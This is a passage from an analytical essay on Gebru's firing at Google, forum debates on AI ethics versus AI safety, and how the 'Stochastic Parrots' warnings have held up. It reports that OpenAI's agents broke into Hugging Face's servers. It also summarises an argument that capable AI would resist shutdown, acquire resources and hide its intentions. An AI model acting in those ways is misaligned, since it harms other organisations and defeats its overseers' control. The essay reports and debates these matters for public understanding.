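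Dean's standard would do harm as a general rule for research on risks. Gebru and Buolamwini's measurements of face-analysis software were useful whether or not the researchers could fix it, and the companies selling the software were better placed to do that. The standard makes more sense as advice to reviewers, who can ask for a paragraph on existing remedies and then approve the paper.

### Would researchers stay away from Google?

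Sumpter's article also criticized Google's research, which he thought had relied too heavily on neural networks and lost originality. He told the commenters that Gebru's firing was "symptomatic of some deep problems". Many of them thought he had attached a famous name to a weak argument. One stopped reading when he thought Sumpter was claiming that Google's last good paper appeared in 2017. Sumpter replied that he had called 2017 the high point, and that good papers were still coming out but with less novelty and more angst.

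When others suspected him of a personal motive, he answered that he was a university professor with no reason to be disappointed with Google, and that he might be wrong. He added that he had used "literary devices" to keep the article easy to follow. A critic replied that leaving out major recent results was cherry-picking. Several people mentioned AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and was built by Google's sister company DeepMind. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

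Sumpter also defended Gebru and Mitchell as researchers. He wrote that their work was widely considered high quality, and asked whether someone who agreed that ethics was important would leave them off a top-ten list, and whom they would put on it instead. Nobody who replied gave a list.

The user bo1024, who claimed to be in the research community, thought others were underestimating the damage to Google's ability to recruit researchers. They wrote that machine learning was the hottest area of computer science, that its ethics was possibly the hottest subfield, and that researchers pay attention to how employers behave. They believed Microsoft's research division was still suffering from closing its Silicon Valley lab without warning, which showed everyone there that their jobs were insecure and led many of them to leave for universities.

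Tinyhouse rejected the comparison with Microsoft, saying it had dismissed a whole lab of people who had done nothing wrong. Tinyhouse thought the only researchers who would now avoid Google were those it was better off without. Another user asked whether anyone would rather build an AI team around Dean and LeCun or around Gebru, and imagined a language researcher worrying that a colleague would accuse them of racism because their model did better on Indo-European languages. A more cynical forecast was that candidates would ask for a higher salary to cover the risk, Google would easily afford it, and the company would lose a few people who cared about its values without any visible effect on numbers.

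One commenter expected AI ethics research at Google to implode, but not AI research as a whole. They wrote that Google's wider AI research would implode only if the company lost major research leaders, meaning well-known scientists who shield their staff from corporate interference.

Samy Bengio, Gebru's former manager, fitted that description, and he resigned on 6 April 2021. Reuters' *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings* called him the highest-profile employee to leave so far, after about 14 years there. At least two engineers had already quit in protest at Gebru's dismissal. Bengio had publicly said he was "stunned" by her removal, and Google had since reduced his responsibilities in a reorganisation, according to The Daily Dot.

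His own explanation was less pointed. *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021) reported that he was leaving to pursue other opportunities, and The Daily Star's *High-ranking researcher resigns from Google AI team* noted that his farewell email did not mention Gebru or Mitchell. The dispute probably contributed to his decision, but the smaller job could have been reason enough. Android Central's *Ex-Google AI manager heads to Apple after Timnit Gebru controversy* (2021) reported that he then went to Apple, so he was still willing to work for a large technology company. On the day he resigned, Mitchell tweeted that job offers were just starting and that more resignations were likely.

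Google tried to repair some of the damage. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) reported that on the day Google fired Mitchell, it told staff it had finished investigating Gebru's exit but did not release the findings. It also told employees that it would adjust its policies on diversity and research, according to Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader* (2021), and promised new procedures for sensitive departures. Without the findings, outsiders could not tell whether these changes addressed what had gone wrong. Google also continued its work on AI ethics, and *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* reported that Croak's new centre would coordinate work across ten teams. The programme had not imploded, but its larger size did not necessarily make it more independent.

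Tinyhouse had also predicted that good ethics researchers would struggle to find jobs in industry because of the reputation Gebru and Mitchell had given the field. Later in 2021, Mitchell joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and became its chief ethics scientist. Gebru founded DAIR, an independent research institute, that December. Two famous people are a poor sample of a profession, but the prediction should have been easiest to confirm in their cases.

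Google's AI research remains among the strongest in the world. Bo1024 was right that Google would lose some respected people because of the firings, but the cynical forecast about salaries and numbers has been the most accurate.

### The OpenAI dismissals of 2026

A similar dispute broke out at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 over the firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* (Washenko, 2026) reported on 1 October that they were accused of sharing information with an outside AI safety group. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the three described the circumstances of their firings in a public letter, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

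Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that OpenAI said the researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company had told him it objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. He replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, by coincidence the company Mitchell had joined. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three told NPR that OpenAI's reasons were pretexts (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

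As with Mitchell, the company alleges a breach of information rules, the researchers allege retaliation, and outsiders cannot examine the material. But these researchers' work is harder to dismiss as remote from the business, because OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company. The argument about credibility also applies more directly here, because an outside investigation reassures the public only if employees can talk to the investigators, and a company with secrets needs clear rules about what they may share. OpenAI did not say which rule the three had broken. The researchers feared that their dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety, the kind of damage bo1024 had expected at Google.

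## Did commenters set AI ethics against AI safety?

Commenters did not at first set AI ethics against AI safety. In the December 2020 thread and the thread on Sumpter's article, they contrasted ethics work with technical research, Google's business interests or what they saw as political activism. Nobody suggested that Gebru's team should have been worrying about more powerful AI instead, and the words "safety", "existential" and "alignment" (making an AI system's goals match what people want) do not appear in the copies of either thread.

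A few people in the 2021 thread brought up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, but they treated it as an engineering goal. One thought neural networks were probably not the path to AGI but excused Google's focus on them because they were delivering results. This commenter would have been less lenient with OpenAI, which was openly committed to AGI. Another said the standard design of computers was keeping AGI out of reach, and neither commenter asked whether AGI would be dangerous.

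### The quarrel outside Hacker News

Gebru made the contrast explicit in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, an essay Wired published on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety. It was under scrutiny at the time for its ties to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange had just collapsed. Gebru described the movement as overwhelmingly white and male, and argued that its ideology was driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety.

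Effective altruists disagreed about how to answer Gebru when she criticised AI safety in a Twitter thread. One asked on a forum for a kind and thoughtful response, and warned that personal attacks would make the movement look bad. Another thought that one reply made unnecessary concessions to someone who would probably never be satisfied.

The argument reached a much larger audience in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", and the paper's four listed authors objected publicly within days.

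They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these. *Ethicists fire back at AI pause letter* (2023) reports that they called longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, a "dangerous ideology". They wanted attention on harms already happening, which PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists as exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media and power concentrated in a few hands. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a summary on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR, attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations"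 and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and labour practices.

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also objected that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She added that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

The two sides were closer on policy than this language suggests. In their 2021 paper, Gebru and her co-authors urged the field to leave "the path of ever larger LMs" (language models), and a commenter quoted the passage in the thread thdr started in June 2026. Both groups wanted companies to slow down, but for different reasons. According to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the main real difference is how likely people think AI is to escape human control. Many safety researchers expect uncontrollable systems to become possible eventually, while many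 ethics researchers consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future.

Häggström (2024), a mathematician who wants the two fields to be allies, answered for the safety side in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He thinks the quarrel depends on whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms and whether catastrophe is a real possibility.

He argues that attention is not necessarily fixed, because alarm about one risk may make people more interested in AI's effects generally. The evidence so far tends to support him. Grunewald's *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* (2023) looked at new policies, web searches, the Twitter followings of ethics advocates, funding for groups that work on current harms, and parallels from environmentalism. It found some reason to think that current harms had not lost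 attention or resources, though none of the evidence was conclusive. Häggström also cites an experiment by Friedrich in which people who had first read about safety concerns showed more support for tackling ethics problems. Neither study can show how much attention ethics would have received if nobody had talked about extinction, but people who confidently claim that safety crowds out ethics have less evidence.

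Häggström's case for catastrophic risk starts with evolution, which produced human intelligence through a crude search. Brains are therefore unlikely to be the best possible thinking machines, and people should be able to build better ones. He argues that recent progress suggests this may take years rather than many decades, especially once AI can do AI research. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so a very capable system need not value human welfare. Whatever its goal, it would have reasons to resist shutdown, acquire resources and hide its intentions until it was strong enough to act on them. Häggström accepts that the claims about goals are unproven, but thinks it would be foolish to ignore them.

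He complains that ethics researchers who dismiss this argument rarely explain where it goes wrong. He speculates, for example, that people used to analysing conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups struggle to make sense of a disaster that kills everyone. He admits that this is the most speculative part of the essay, and it is also the weakest. It is a guess about motives, similar to the claim that safety researchers discuss extinction only to distract regulators, which they object to.

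Häggström also accuses Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes with her, of deceptively cutting a quotation from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had said that smarter-than-human AI was a more serious threat than bias, but that people urgently needed to confront bias too. Häggström says Gebru and Torres left out the second part. But he concedes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all profess concern for safety while racing to build more powerful systems, which supports Gebru's essay in Wired.

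He bases his hope for an alliance on the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that AI companies do not know how to control their systems. Until they do, Alexander argues, neither the people who want less racist AI nor the people who fear extinction will get what they want.

### The August 2025 thread

None of the four threads is about these texts, but by August 2025 commenters were using the same vocabulary. In thread 44823094, one commenter complained that groups working on AI ethics, AI safety and privacy care more about "governance structures" than about solving problems. The commenter said they had yet to meet anyone in AI safety who could rename a file in Linux.

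One commenter replied that many safety researchers can build and train a language model from scratch. Another wondered whether the complaint was really about ethics, and said that the only person in AI ethics most people have heard of is Gebru, who is technically trained, with two degrees in electrical engineering and a doctorate in computer vision.

One commenter then distinguished AI ethics from AI safety. They agreed that Gebru could use Linux, but wrote that she had done no safety work at Google, and that the closest she came was complaining that language models might say things she did not like. They wrote that "serious" safety researchers do things like understanding neural circuits. This means tracing which parts of a network carry out which steps of a computation, to learn why a model behaves as it does.

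If safety means keeping very capable systems under control, it is fair to say Gebru worked on something else, and Häggström divides the fields in much the same way. But studying circuits is only one kind of safety research. METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face was also safety work, though it was about the agents' conduct. The comment also trivialises ethics research by reducing it to a model saying something Gebru disliked. The harms can be more serious, as when police arrested a Palestinian man over a mistranslated greeting.

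Others replied that safety is much broader. One wrote that Gebru's work belongs in the category, even though she would deny the value of anything she classes as "TESCREAL", Torres's acronym for seven overlapping movements that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. This commenter compared AI safety with safety in ordinary computing, which ranges from minimum ages on social media to proving that medical software cannot repeat the Therac-25 accidents, in which a radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses. Another suggested it would be strange if the co-lead of an Ethical AI team did no safety work. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* similarly objects that using "safety" only for extinction implies that bias is not a safety matter for the people it harms.

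The broad definition fits ordinary English better, but the narrow one is useful for describing a particular researcher's work. Much of this exchange was about who deserves a respectable label, which commenters could argue about without saying whether losing control of AI was likely.

Commenters got closer to the real disagreement in a long digression about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots from harming people. One argued that we need a framework for how humans will use AI to harm each other, not for how AI will harm humans by itself. Another replied that nobody would call a steel mill safe just because it had safeguards to stop workers from deliberately hurting each other with the machines. DAIR's statement fits the first view, since it traces harm to people and corporations, and Häggström's essay fits the second. The steel mill comparison is a good argument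 against excluding autonomous harm altogether, but it doesn't justify neglecting deliberate misuse.

Two other comments raise a problem for Häggström's proposed alliance. According to one, talk of "alignment" hides the differences between a system's maker, its user and the rest of society. According to the other, the only alignment anyone can count on is with the company's goals. If that is right, better control over AI would satisfy ethics researchers only when the company shared their goals.

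### Had the paper's warnings come true?

The June 2026 thread was mostly about whether Gebru and her co-authors had been right. The post that thdr submitted listed five warnings, on understanding, bias, energy, unauditable data and concentrated power, and said all had come true. Several commenters complained that it gave no sources, and one found a possible original on Twitter, from an account that the site had since suspended, apparently for being a bot.

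Its examples of bias were an Amazon hiring tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women", hospital software that underestimated the needs of Black patients, and Apple Card credit limits that were reportedly ten times lower for wives than for husbands. Simon Willison, a programmer known for writing about language models, looked up the stories, which dated from 2018 and 2019, before the paper came out. None involved a language model. The stories may help explain why the authors expected trouble, but they cannot show that a prediction about language models came true.

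The user keeda argued more broadly that the warnings came from experience with older systems trained on narrow data, such as a company's past hiring decisions. Language models learn from so much text that some biases may cancel out, and developers then adjust the models using people's ratings of their answers. keeda offered this as a possibility, without evidence.

On the other side, skupig linked to research from August 2025 that tested how confident models were about whom a pronoun referred to, for example whether "she" in a sentence meant the nurse or the doctor. skupig thought it showed convincingly that models still absorb bias that can affect their predictions. tptacek, the thread's most active critic of the paper, objected that the researchers had used last-generation models with downloadable weights and had tried to trick them. A difference in confidence is still evidence of bias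 inside a model, though it does not measure how often users of a leading product get worse answers. tptacek agreed that bias would be serious in decisions such as lending, but thought it had little to do with most everyday use.

ipython described an example from a demonstration about a year earlier. He had set up a medical app in which Anthropic's model Claude was to give patient records only to doctors. When he claimed to be "Doctor Alice", after starting as a receptionist, the model refused and explained that she could not be a doctor because she was a woman. tptacek suspected that the setup had mentioned a male doctor and no female one, and asked whether ipython had tried it with the genders swapped. That would be the right test, and ipython had not answered when the copy was made.

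One commenter recalled bias in the other direction, when a Google image generator overcorrected and produced Black Nazis and Asian kings of medieval England. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was right that models pick up bias from their training text, but the thread contains little evidence for the post's claim that today's leading models amplify it.

The energy warning has held up better. A sceptic was amused that the post compared training a model to the lifetime emissions of only five cars, but that figure covers one training run, not the industry that grew up around these models. ted_dunning pointed to polluting gas turbines powering a data centre for Musk's company xAI in Mississippi, and to a planned data centre in Utah that he said would use more energy than the whole state does now. The turbines are close to what the paper warned about, because the neighbours breathe the exhaust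 whether or not they benefit from the AI.

Some commenters accepted that nobody could audit the training data but doubted that this mattered much. jancsika replied with the post's example of an image model whose developers had accidentally trained it on child sexual abuse material. taeric complained that the paper did not suggest what to do, and camphy correctly recalled that Gebru had a remedy, a data sheet for each dataset like those that come with electronic components. A data sheet would record where the data came from and how the developers checked it, but billions of documents would still be too many for anyone to read. The warning that nobody can audit the data still holds, although automated searches can find some of the worst material.

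There is no good evidence for the post's claim that Google cared most about the fifth warning, on concentrated power, since Simonite could not establish why Google stopped the paper. On the warning itself, themgt pointed to the many Chinese models that anyone can download, and dlcarrier expected home computers to become powerful enough to train models as well as run them. Downloadable models weaken the companies' hold, but somebody still has to pay for training them. contagiousflow noted that whoever controls a model can tune its opinions, as Musk's company had done with its chatbot Grok. rdedev worried more that AI agents would centralise work itself, a danger few people had in mind when the paper came out.

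Even in this thread, few people set ethics against safety. One commenter wrote that the main danger was often systems that seem capable and then fail in surprising ways, rather than what science fiction or "EA-adjacent prophets" warn about (EA is effective altruism). Another, keeda, called the people who had worried about bias before language models "safety researchers". No one objected, though ten months earlier a commenter had said Gebru was not a safety researcher.

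### Why the parrot matters to the split

The remaining warning was that language models would sound fluent without understanding anything. themgt quoted the paper's description of them as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". Legend2440 called this the paper's most notable claim and thought it had aged very poorly, since models can prove theorems, follow instructions and complete complex tasks.

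The "stochastic parrot" metaphor was wrong about what models can do. In "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), Scott Aaronson described how OpenAI's AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. That is hard to describe as haphazard stitching. However, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was about systems that had learned only to predict text, and developers now also train models by rewarding them for successful answers.

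Whether such a system understands its proof is a separate question. plastic-enjoyer argued that language models had shown that proving theorems never required understanding, only recombining things. Legend2440 called this circular, because someone who has decided in advance that models cannot understand will conclude that whatever they do needs no understanding. morpheos137 asked what a model without understanding would be unable to do. That is a good challenge to anyone who expects models to fail because they lack understanding, but a philosopher who thinks understanding requires experience of the world could accept every proof and still deny that the model understands. tptacek largely shared the philosophical doubts about what models are doing, but thought Gebru was wrong to attack their usefulness.

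The paper was also right that fluent text would mislead people. ted_dunning gave the example of court filings with invented citations. Those errors are a reason to check a model's work, but a model that makes them can still be very capable at other tasks.

The parrot claim affects the split because Häggström's argument depends on AI becoming capable enough to challenge human control. Someone who thinks language models only imitate competence can reject that step and regard catastrophe as a fantasy that distracts from real victims. The reply to the pause letter, which scorns imagined digital minds, reads much like this. Evidence that the models are capable removes that reason for dismissing the risk. The risk also doesn't depend on whether AI understands anything in the philosopher's sense. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face though nobody had settled whether they understood what they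 were doing.

Capability alone does not show that catastrophe is likely. A system that can prove a famous conjecture does not necessarily have the goal of escaping human control, so Häggström's claims about goals need separate evidence. A sceptic can still dispute those claims or argue that people will keep control, but can no longer rely on the idea that language models are just parrots.
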